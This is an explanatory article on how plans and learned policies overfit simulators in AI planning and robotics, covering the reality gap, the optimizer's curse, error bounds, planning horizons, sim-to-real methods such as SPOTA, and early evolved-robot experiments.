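# Plans that succeed in simulation and fail in the real world: overfitting to the simulator in AI planning

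## What it means for a plan to overfit a simulator

A plan overfits a simulator when it scores well there because of something the simulator gets wrong. This can happen wherever people or algorithms try out behaviour in a model of the world before using it in the real one, as in robotics, game playing, air combat and military planning.

Suppose a courier firm looks for the fastest route from its depot to a hospital using a traffic simulator in which traffic lights never fail. The main road, with fourteen sets of lights, takes 41 simulated minutes, and the ring road, which has none, takes 44, so the program returns the main road. In the real city, a set of lights on the main road breaks down one day in five and the queue adds 25 minutes, which brings the road's average to 46. The firm expected to save three minutes a trip but loses two on average. The simulator may have been accurate to the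 second on days when the lights worked, but leaving out breakdowns made its estimate too low for the main road alone, and this error led the program to return that route.

### The terms

A simulator is any program or set of rules, such as traffic software or the rulebook of a wargame, that stands in for the real environment and determines what would follow from an action. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each situation, such as "if the queue ahead is longer than 200 metres, turn left". A plan is a sequence of actions or a policy fixed in advance.

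The return is the total score a policy collects over one run. Roboticists usually discount it, so that later points count for less. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $M$ in the standard way, which comes to

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

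Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over runs.

Reinforcement learning methods find a policy by trial and error. The algorithm tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts the policy towards whatever raised the total reward. Where the task has an opponent, programmers often use self-play, in which the policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself. A method that learns nothing can also overfit the simulator if it searches many candidates and keeps the top scorer, as the courier's program does when it compares routes and returns the best one.

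Transfer means taking a policy developed in a simulator and using it in the real environment. In zero-shot transfer, the policy gets no further training there.

That leaves the reality gap, a term with two senses that writers often run together. It can mean the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real environment behaves, or it can mean the loss of performance that follows. Aljalbout and colleagues keep them apart, and call the latter the performance gap:

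$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, drop the absolute value and subtract real performance from simulated performance. The sign is worth keeping because a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a performance gap on the absolute measure. Its simulated score was too low, which is the opposite of the courier's problem.

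A large difference between the simulator and the world doesn't necessarily cause a large loss, either. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that nobody can copy the world exactly, but a policy can still transfer successfully if it tolerates the differences. If both of the courier's routes had crossed the same fourteen sets of traffic lights, the program's time estimates would have been wrong, but it would still have picked the right route.

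### What researchers call it

"Tactical overfitting" has no settled technical definition, but "overfitting" alone is used for the general problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to models that train only in clean simulated environments and then fail when they meet real friction, imprecise motors and noisy sensors. Narrower terms in the research literature include simulator exploitation, which means gaining score through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a learning algorithm will use a physical impossibility that the simulator allows if doing so raises the score. They warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. They use the term simulation optimisation bias for the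 amount by which an optimised policy's simulated score overstates its true value because the optimiser chose the policy for that score.

"Exploitation" does not imply intent. The algorithm keeps whichever behaviour scores higher, and the score does not show how much of it comes from errors in the simulator.

A policy can also do badly in the real world without having exploited anything. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a benchmark study from 2026, tested a game-playing agent trained in simulation on physical systems where it saw the game through a camera. The agent scored below 0.03 on a scale normalised to human performance, while an agent trained on the full real-world system from the start scored about 0.49. The task was therefore feasible, and the first agent did badly because of where it had trained. But even a steep drop in score can't establish exploitation. A camera picture differs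 from a clean game screen, and the unfamiliar input may be enough to explain the drop. Showing exploitation requires identifying the particular behaviour and the simulator error it depends on.

### Three problems that look similar

Ordinary overfitting happens when a statistical model fits chance patterns in a limited set of training data. The usual check is to test the model on data held back from training. A plan can pass this check in a simulator and still fail in the real world. The courier could take the main road on a thousand new simulated days and get a good time on every one, because the lights work on all of them. More data of the same kind would fix ordinary overfitting, but here it only makes the firm more confident. The two problems overlap when engineers train a policy across many randomly varied simulators, because the policy can overfit to the particular sample of simulators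 used in training. Muratore and colleagues' estimator measures this overfitting.

A plan can hold up under varied simulated conditions and still be overfit to the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes robustness, or stability under changes, from correspondence with reality, and notes that robustness doesn't establish correspondence. For example, a route may succeed in every random traffic simulation but fail at a broken traffic light because the simulator never generates one. The paper also sets aside simulator non-determinism, where repeated runs of the same test give different results. This is a separate problem, though it makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure.

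A badly chosen goal is a different fault from overfitting. Suppose the firm scores routes by travel time, but the hospital mostly cares whether blood samples arrive cold. The planner would choose the wrong route even with a perfect simulator. One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the planner would still produce disappointing plans if every detail of the simulator were corrected. If it would, the goal was at fault.

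The surveys differ slightly on where this distinction falls. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) counts a reward that fails to reflect the real objective as one form of the gap, and attributes it to incomplete modelling of the task and to knock-on effects from mismatched observations, actions and transitions. A perfect simulator would eliminate the knock-on effects. It would also fix incomplete modelling if the designer had left out part of the world, but not if the designer had left out part of what people wanted.

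A plan can also fail because the world changes after it is made. For example, a simulator that matched a city in March becomes inaccurate if the council closes a bridge in June. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) starts from the observation that a policy computed from a simulator calibrated to historical data is optimal for the system that produced the data. The paper proves that if the system drifts slightly, the gap in value between the old policy and the best fixed policy is at most proportional to the drift. The best response to a larger shift depends on how harmful mistakes are. In the paper's stocking problem, where mistakes did little harm, no strategy beat the old policy by more than a few percent. Where mistakes were very harmful and the shift affected few machines, refitting the simulator to data the current policy was already producing recovered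 the new best action, while strategies that used deliberate exploration did worse than leaving the policy unchanged.

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" loosely. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, lists "unseen state distribution shift" among its gaps and means any mismatch between the observations in training and those in deployment, including one present from the first day. When the mismatch began helps distinguish overfitting from a later change in the world. A plan that overfits its simulator never performs as well in reality as it scored in simulation, whereas a plan made outdated by later changes works for a while. A simulator built on last year's traffic counts can have both faults, and then someone has to measure the real system to find out which one caused the failure.

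### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

Da and colleagues sort the gap between simulation and reality by the parts of a decision problem: observation, action, transition (what state follows from an action) and reward. Aljalbout and colleagues sort it by dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Both lists suit a single robot. Dividing the simulator's errors into physics, information, opponents and scoring rules helps cover board games and wargames as well.

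Physics covers how the world moves. Aljalbout and colleagues report that most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, though real links bend and vibrate under load. Contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform, and surfaces stick, slip and separate, but simulators commonly reduce all of this to point contacts or springs. A policy that learned to grasp objects under those assumptions may drop real ones. Simulators also rarely model the battery, and when a real battery's voltage sags under load, the motors can no longer deliver the torque the policy requires. Da and colleagues note that most simulators let actions take effect immediately, whereas real machinery lags.

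A plan can overfit a simulator by relying on information the agent won't have in the real world. A simulator holds the exact position of every object in memory, and it is easy to give all of this to the policy. On the real system, the policy gets a camera image with calibration errors and changing light, a gap the robot-hand paper lists. In the courier's case, the program might route vans by the length of every queue in the city when the driver can see only the street ahead. That plan would be impossible to carry out even if the simulated traffic were flawless.

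Other people, including opponents, are the hardest part of the world to specify in a simulator. Robot simulators usually represent humans as simplified agents with preset motion patterns and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. They classify human behavior as part of the dynamics, which is formally correct, but it deserves separate treatment because a simulator can have perfect physics and still model people wrongly. A board game program, for example, uses exactly the real rules, so it can only misrepresent the other player. People also respond to what others do, so a shortcut may stop saving time if every courier in the city adopts it.

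Scoring rules determine what counts as success: whether the parcel arrived, the shot hit or the ship sank. Wargamers call this adjudication, and written rules, software or human judges may do it. A scoring error is easy to confuse with a badly chosen goal. If the firm wants deliveries, and the program records one each time a van reaches the hospital gate, the goal is sound but the program miscounts deliveries. Da and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because designers tend to write the reward by working with the simulator, which is readily available, rather than by measuring the real world. They therefore leave out cases that occur only in the real world.

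### Why people plan in simulators anyway

The alternatives to simulation are usually worse. Muratore and colleagues point out that experiments on real robots take time, need experts and wear out expensive equipment. A modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, each faster than real time. It can also repeat a test exactly, which a physical laboratory can't, and without repeatable tests it is hard to tell whether one algorithm is better than another.

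Danger is another reason to use a simulator. An algorithm that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and in a hospital ward or on a busy road those mistakes could hurt people. Nor can a car maker have a child run into traffic a thousand times, or a military start a war to test its plan. Engineers have partly addressed the problem by driving a real car on real roads while software added virtual hazards to its camera images. Using the car's real physics removes some sources of error, but the hazards still behave as a programmer assumed they would.

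*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) makes the same case for simulators, as controlled, safe and cheap, and names simplification as a major contributor to the reality gap. Simplifications such as point contacts and coarse time steps make a simulator fast enough to run millions of trials, but they also make it inaccurate. Because extra accuracy takes more computing time, anyone who wants more trials has a reason to accept a less accurate simulator, and more trials give the search more chances to find an error that raises a plan's score.

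Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that simulation and prototyping tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". In 2016 the safety researcher David Woods discussed this under the name "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle, and spelled out the implication: the real world is typically far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to work outside the demonstration. Alderson and Doyle argue that getting a function to work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work across the variations of a real environment. They were writing about networked infrastructure, and this is their engineering judgement rather than a measured result. If they are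 right, a successful simulated demonstration may come quite early in the work.

Doyle's catch can occur without an optimiser. A team can fool itself by choosing favourable conditions for its demonstration, and a sceptical colleague can ask to see unfavourable ones. When a search algorithm produces the plan, it tends towards behaviour that benefits from favourable conditions without anyone having to choose them, and the team may not know which conditions the plan relies on. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) revisits the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't distinguish the world in its model from the world it is in, so it does what is right for the modelled world even when the real one differs, just as the courier's main road is the correct answer for a city where the lights always work.

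## Why the best-scoring plan disappoints: the mathematics and two controlled experiments

The courier firm lost two minutes a trip by following its simulator. A line of algebra splits that loss into three parts, and the same split works for any simulator and planner.

Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that does best in the real environment and $\hat{\pi}$ for the one that scores best in the simulator. The real loss from using $\hat{\pi}$ is

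$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{difference in simulated score}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{sim}}(\hat{\pi}) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}$$

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same simulated scores, so the equation holds without further assumptions. The difference in simulated score is never positive, because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest score in the simulator. Any loss must therefore occur because the simulator scores the best policy too low, the chosen one too high, or both.

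In the courier example, each minute counts as minus one point. The ring road was the better route in reality, and its simulated time of 44 minutes was correct, so the underrating is 0. The main road's simulated time was 41 minutes, three minutes faster, so the difference in simulated score is −3. Its real average was 46 minutes, so the overrating is 5. The total is 0 − 3 + 5, or two minutes.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this split to put an upper bound on the loss. They drop the difference in simulated score and add the absolute values of the other two parts, so the loss can't exceed the simulator's error on the best policy plus its error on the chosen one. This bound is often pessimistic because it counts errors that affect both policies equally, such as ten minutes of unmodelled roadworks on each route, even though they cancel out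 in the actual loss.

### How small errors grow with the horizon

Underrating and overrating both compare one policy's value in two environments. A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far apart those values can be. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

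Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for a single step. Each state's transition error is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible next state, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest such sum. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states in the worst case. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

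The effective horizon is squared in the formula's transition-error term. A step to the wrong state can eliminate all the reward still to come, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this can happen at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A reward error changes the total by only its own size at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats transition errors as more serious.

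Suppose the rewards are exact and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. With an effective horizon of 10, the lemma bounds the error at 0.9 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100, the bound is 99 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma exaggerates the problem at long horizons. Its usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step, and over enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap after each step, and obtained

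$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the same 1% error and a horizon of 100, this gives about 50 points instead of 99. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed two environments that differ by exactly this amount. One is a machine that earns a point per step for ever, and the other is the same machine with a small chance at each step of breaking down permanently. If a simulator leaves out a real 1% chance of permanent breakdown, it values the machine at 100 when the true value is about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from changing how people train simulators, since a sharper analysis of the error won't help.

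The lemma also requires the simulator to be accurate everywhere, which is hard to check. The model-based survey gives a second version that measures a learned simulator's error only on the kind of data used to build it, but must add a penalty for how far the evaluated policy departs from the policy that collected the data. A search that moves towards unfamiliar behaviour raises this penalty, even if the simulator is very accurate on the data used to build it.

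### The optimizer's curse

The simulation lemma limits the size of an error but not its direction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if the estimate for each alternative is unbiased, the estimate for the highest-scoring alternative will on average be too high. Because of this optimizer's curse, a simulator that is right on average across plans will still, on average, overrate the chosen plan.

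The theorem follows from the loss equation. The real loss can't be negative, and the truly best plan can't have a higher simulated score than the chosen plan, so the simulator must overrate the chosen plan by at least as much as it overrates the truly best one. If the estimates are unbiased, the error for the truly best plan averages zero, so the overrating of the chosen plan averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever errors sometimes change which plan wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the theorem by the same comparison.

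Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three alternatives that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value are independent and normally distributed around zero. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero, which is the expected disappointment. It rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and to 1.54 with ten.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the alternatives have equal true values, though the choice between them then makes no difference. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the right alternative 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in a *Correction* that their simulation model had contained an error. The corrected disappointment is larger and shrinks more slowly as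 the true values move apart.

Errors that all the plans share cause less disappointment. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen alternative's estimate has a 75% chance of being too high, because the decision maker picks a high estimate whenever there is one. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50% and the average disappointment disappears.

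Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate of how good such plans usually are. This pulls extreme scores back towards the average, and it removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions are right. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may have no good way to obtain those distributions. A numerical example shows that this objection matters a great deal for simulators.

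### When more search makes the plan worse

Suppose a program generates plans whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 35. Since true values and errors have the same spread, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the plan with the highest score has an average true value of about 18.

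If the program searches 10,000 plans instead, the best score rises to about 54, and the plan with that score is worth about 27. The disappointment grows from 18 points to 27, even though the plan is better than the one from the smaller search. Judged only by the gap between score and outcome, the extra search would look like a mistake.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the simulator that adds 100 points to its score, though the plan is worth nothing in reality. If the search includes any such plans, one of them will almost certainly win, because it scores about 100 and the best of the other plans scores far less. With 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the flaw, so the winner's expected true value is 90% of 18, or about 16. With 10,000 plans, about ten trigger the flaw, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10,000, so the winner's expected true value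 is about 0.

| Plans searched | Best score without the flaw | True value without the flaw | True value with the flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 0 |

With the flaw, the best number of plans to search is between 100 and 200. Beyond that, each extra plan is more likely to trigger the flaw than to improve on a good plan already found.

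The two simulators are almost equally accurate by the usual measures. The flaw raises the average error by a tenth of a point and the root-mean-square error from 10 to about 10.5. Testing random plans doesn't help much either, because a test of 100 has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. Testing the plans with the highest scores would work much better.

In a simulator without this flaw but with ordinary errors three times as large, the best-scoring of 100 plans has a true value of about 8, and the best-scoring of 10,000 has a true value of about 12. The latter plan scores about 122, which overstates its value by about 110 points. Extra search still helps here, although ordinary errors make it less productive. Rare large errors make extra search harmful because, above a certain score, a higher score no longer indicates a better plan. In the flawed simulator, that threshold is about 68, above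 which a plan is more likely to be flawed than not.

Smith and Winkler's correction would work here if the analyst knew about the flaw, since a score of 100 would then count as evidence against a plan. An analyst who assumed ordinary errors would halve every score, and the flawed plan would drop from 100 to 50 but still rank first.

### Planning less far ahead

Searching fewer plans can limit the damage, and so can looking less far into the future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the second approach in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using simulators built from small amounts of data. They distinguished $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the discount factor that defines the real objective, from $\gamma$, the one the planner uses. People usually lower $\gamma$ to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues argued that a lower $\gamma$ can also produce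 a better policy, even with unlimited computing time.

Their explanation is that a short horizon reduces the number of policies that can be optimal. If $\gamma$ is 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so without ties only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies can be optimal under some set of transitions. With two actions and ten states there are 1,024 policies, and under mild conditions at least 256 of them can be optimal once $\gamma$ is high enough. A planner with noisy data then has many more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of the noise.

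They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ counts the policies that can be optimal. The left-hand fraction is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The rest is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The best planning horizon is usually intermediate, and moves towards the true horizon as data accumulate.

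To test this, they generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. For each problem they collected data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, with 1,000 data sets of each size. They estimated a model from every data set, computed the best policy in that model for each of eleven values of $\gamma$, and evaluated each policy in the original problem. Because the original problem was also a computer model, they could measure the real loss exactly.

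The loss fell as the planning horizon grew, then rose again when the horizon became too long. The best $\gamma$ increased with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it averaged no more than about 0.65, an effective horizon of roughly three steps. In a related test, each policy's score in the estimated model kept improving as $\gamma$ rose, so choosing $\gamma$ by that score would have led to the longest horizon.

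The same pattern appeared in a planner with a perfect model but too little time to search it. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a method that samples possible futures from the current position, on a benchmark problem called RockSample with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward at all three sample counts, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

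The best $\gamma$ isn't known in advance, so Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and scoring the policy on a model built from the rest. No fixed $\gamma$ was best at every data size, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each one. Cross-validation works here because the model's errors, unlike the courier's missing breakdowns, come from chance variation in a small sample, so scoring on a different sample reveals them.

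A single horizon may also be too crude if the model is accurate in some situations and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where that error is small. In the paper's experiments, the method learned policies more efficiently than the baselines.

### Estimating the bias before deployment

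Jiang and colleagues could compute the real loss because their true environment ran on a computer. Roboticists can't do this, so Muratore and colleagues tried to estimate simulation optimisation bias from simulations alone. They introduced their algorithm, SPOTA, at a conference in 2018. The later journal paper added a fuller derivation, a procedure for handling bad estimates and the first tests on real devices.

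They assume that the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, come from a known probability distribution. An engineer draws $n$ sets of parameters $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$ and trains a policy, with adjustable settings $\theta$, to do well on average across the resulting simulators. If $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is that average score, the bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

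The bias is the average best score on a sample of simulators minus the best score possible over the whole distribution of simulators. The sample score is higher because the optimiser tunes the policy to the simulators drawn and then scores it on the same ones. Drawing more simulators reduces the bias.

The bias in the formula is the gap between the chosen policy's score and the true value of the best policy. The chosen policy may be worth less than the best one, so the full disappointment is the bias plus this real loss. In the unflawed example with 100 plans, the best plan's true value is about 25.1 points. The chosen plan's score is 10.4 points above that and its true value is 7.3 points below it, so the total disappointment is 17.7 points.

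Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus and doesn't know which. The person can adjust only the spring and wants to fly as low as possible on average. An optimiser that has seen 30 random draws of the planet will favour whichever one came up more often than expected. In their calculation, the bias after 30 draws was still about 0.9 metres of height.

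SPOTA can't compute the bias directly, so it estimates it by comparing a candidate policy with several reference policies. It trains the candidate on one set of simulators, then draws several new sets and trains a reference on each, starting from the candidate. It runs the candidate and each reference in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much worse the candidate performs. The average shortfall is a cautious estimate because each reference was tuned to the simulators used in its comparison, which tends to overstate how far the candidate is from the best possible policy.

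The algorithm then resamples the recorded shortfalls to get an upper confidence limit on their average. If the limit is below the engineer's threshold, training stops. Otherwise SPOTA draws more simulators and starts again with a new candidate. The method takes a lot of computation, because with ten references it solves the whole learning problem eleven times per round. It also relies on the references being good. If a reference does worse than the candidate, SPOTA looks for a better one among the others, and if there is none it counts the shortfall as zero.

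Muratore and colleagues compared SPOTA with two alternatives on two real laboratory devices. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The first alternative, EPOpt, also trains on varied simulators but concentrates on the ones where the policy does badly. The second was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which they ran on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values. They tested each policy without further training, in 40 trials on the Ball-Balancer and ten on the Cart-Pole.

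PPO's policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but two Ball-Balancer trials and in every Cart-Pole trial. The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt transferred in most cases.

These results support training on varied simulators more than they support the stopping rule, since EPOpt succeeded without one. They also don't establish that PPO exploited an error. Muratore and colleagues suggest that a wrong friction value may explain its failure on the Ball-Balancer, but they didn't run the tests needed to check. Every policy lost more performance between simulation and reality on the Cart-Pole than on the Ball-Balancer, and the researchers suspect this was due to effects missing from their model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

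That gear shows a limit of the method. SPOTA estimates how well a policy will do in new simulators from the same distribution, but Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a real device belongs to that distribution.

### What a guarantee has to assume

Theorists who want to prove that a policy will transfer need a similar assumption. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

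$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{\pi}(\Theta^*) - V^*(\Theta^*)$$

where $\Theta^*$ is the real environment, $V^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total cost there, and $V^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. This is the real loss from the start of this section, written in costs instead of rewards. It differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's simulated and real scores. The courier's main road has a performance gap of five minutes but a sim-to-real gap of two, because the alternative was only two minutes faster.

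Hu and colleagues study systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and random noise, in which the policy sees only noisy measurements. The engineer has a set of simulators and doesn't know which one matches reality. Robust adversarial training picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across the set. If the real environment is in the set, the real shortfall can't exceed that worst case.

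Hu and colleagues prove that the gap grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta H}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of the task and $\delta$ measures the complexity of the simulator set. Making a task four times as long only doubles this bound, so the bound on the loss per step halves. The policy can adjust to the system it is controlling because it can use everything it has observed since the start of the run. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no method could do much better on long tasks in general.

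Hu and colleagues' result improves on a 2021 guarantee for domain randomisation by Chen and colleagues, which relied on a good chance of drawing a simulator very close to the real environment. Hu and colleagues point out that this is unlikely when parameters such as friction can take any value in a range. But both results assume that the real environment is in the simulator set. If every simulator in the set leaves out something real, such as broken traffic lights, neither result gives a guarantee, however many simulators there are.

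Using more simulators can reduce the errors that differ between them, but not an error they all share. If an engineer averages each plan's score over 25 versions of the flawed simulator with independent ordinary errors, the standard deviation of the ordinary error falls from 10 to 2. But if all 25 versions contain the flaw, a flawed plan still scores about 100, while the best of 10,000 ordinary plans scores about 39. Choosing the plan with the best worst-case score would also select the flawed plan. A real trial would reveal the problem, since the plan would return about 0. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses the results of real trials to choose the next simulators for training.

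## Robots trained in simulation: from evolved controllers to randomised physics

Roboticists were arguing about the reality gap long before reinforcement learning became common in robotics. In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how far careful simulation could overcome this problem. They developed controllers for a small wheeled robot in a simulator, loaded them onto the real robot and compared the two behaviours.

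### Too little noise and too much

The robot, a Khepera, is a cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detect nearby objects and can measure ambient light. Jakobi and colleagues wrote equations for its wheels and sensors and fitted the constants to measurements from the real robot. Their simulated world was flat and updated ten times per simulated second.

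The robot had two tasks. In one, it had to cover as much of a 50-centimetre-square arena as possible without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive towards a desk lamp from the far end of a longer arena.

A small neural network controlled the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm designed the network. This kind of algorithm starts with random candidates, scores them in the simulator, and breeds new ones by combining high scorers and making random changes. Each run kept a population of 64 networks and made 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation averaged two trials of 20 simulated seconds. The score for obstacle avoidance was

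$$F = V(1-\sqrt{D})$$

where $V$ measures how fast the wheels turned and $D$ measures how much the robot's turns favoured one side. The formula has no separate penalty for going near objects. Jakobi and colleagues found that it didn't need one in a cluttered arena, where a robot has to avoid objects to keep moving fast and straight.

They varied the noise (random variation) in the simulated sensors and motors, using none, the level they had measured on the real robot, or twice that level. They ran the algorithm five times at each noise level for each task, then gave the resulting controllers two scores out of ten. The behaviour score measured how good and how reliable the controller was in simulation, and the match score measured how closely the real robot reproduced that behaviour.

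| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average behaviour score | Average match score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured level | 6 | 8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Measured level | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye, with only five controllers in each group, so the small differences mean little. But the measured noise level gave the best match on both tasks.

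In a simulation without noise, the robot reacts identically every time it meets the same situation. One controller turned exactly ninety degrees each time, so it circled the arena forever and scored highly. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. It couldn't settle into the circuit, and because its network was blind on one side, it hit objects.

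A controller can also depend on more noise than the real robot has. One light seeker that evolved under double noise was nearly optimal in simulation. On the real robot it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. Its match score was 2, the lowest of the thirty controllers. Its network used one light sensor on each side to control the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were only just in the light, and their readings were never high enough at the same time to drive both wheels forward. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings up together and the robot advanced. The real robot didn't have enough noise for this to happen.

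Adding noise to a simulator doesn't automatically make a controller robust. A search can find behaviour that depends on the noise, just as it can find behaviour that depends on friction or the position of the walls.

Noise also affected how far the simulated scores could be trusted. Without noise, the algorithm tended to produce hit-or-miss controllers, which did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. Each evaluation had only two trials, so such a controller could reach the top of the ranking through lucky starts, another case of the optimizer's curse. The measured level of noise made this less likely because it spoiled most hit-or-miss strategies. With twice that noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations.

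Husbands and Harvey had earlier proposed adding more noise than the real robot showed, hoping this would mask the simulator's other errors. The 1995 experiments gave the idea only inconclusive support. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that Brooks had been too pessimistic about simple robots, because their best controllers behaved almost identically in simulation and reality. They were less hopeful about complicated robots. The Khepera is unusually easy to simulate, yet they still had trouble modelling the interference between its sensors' two modes.

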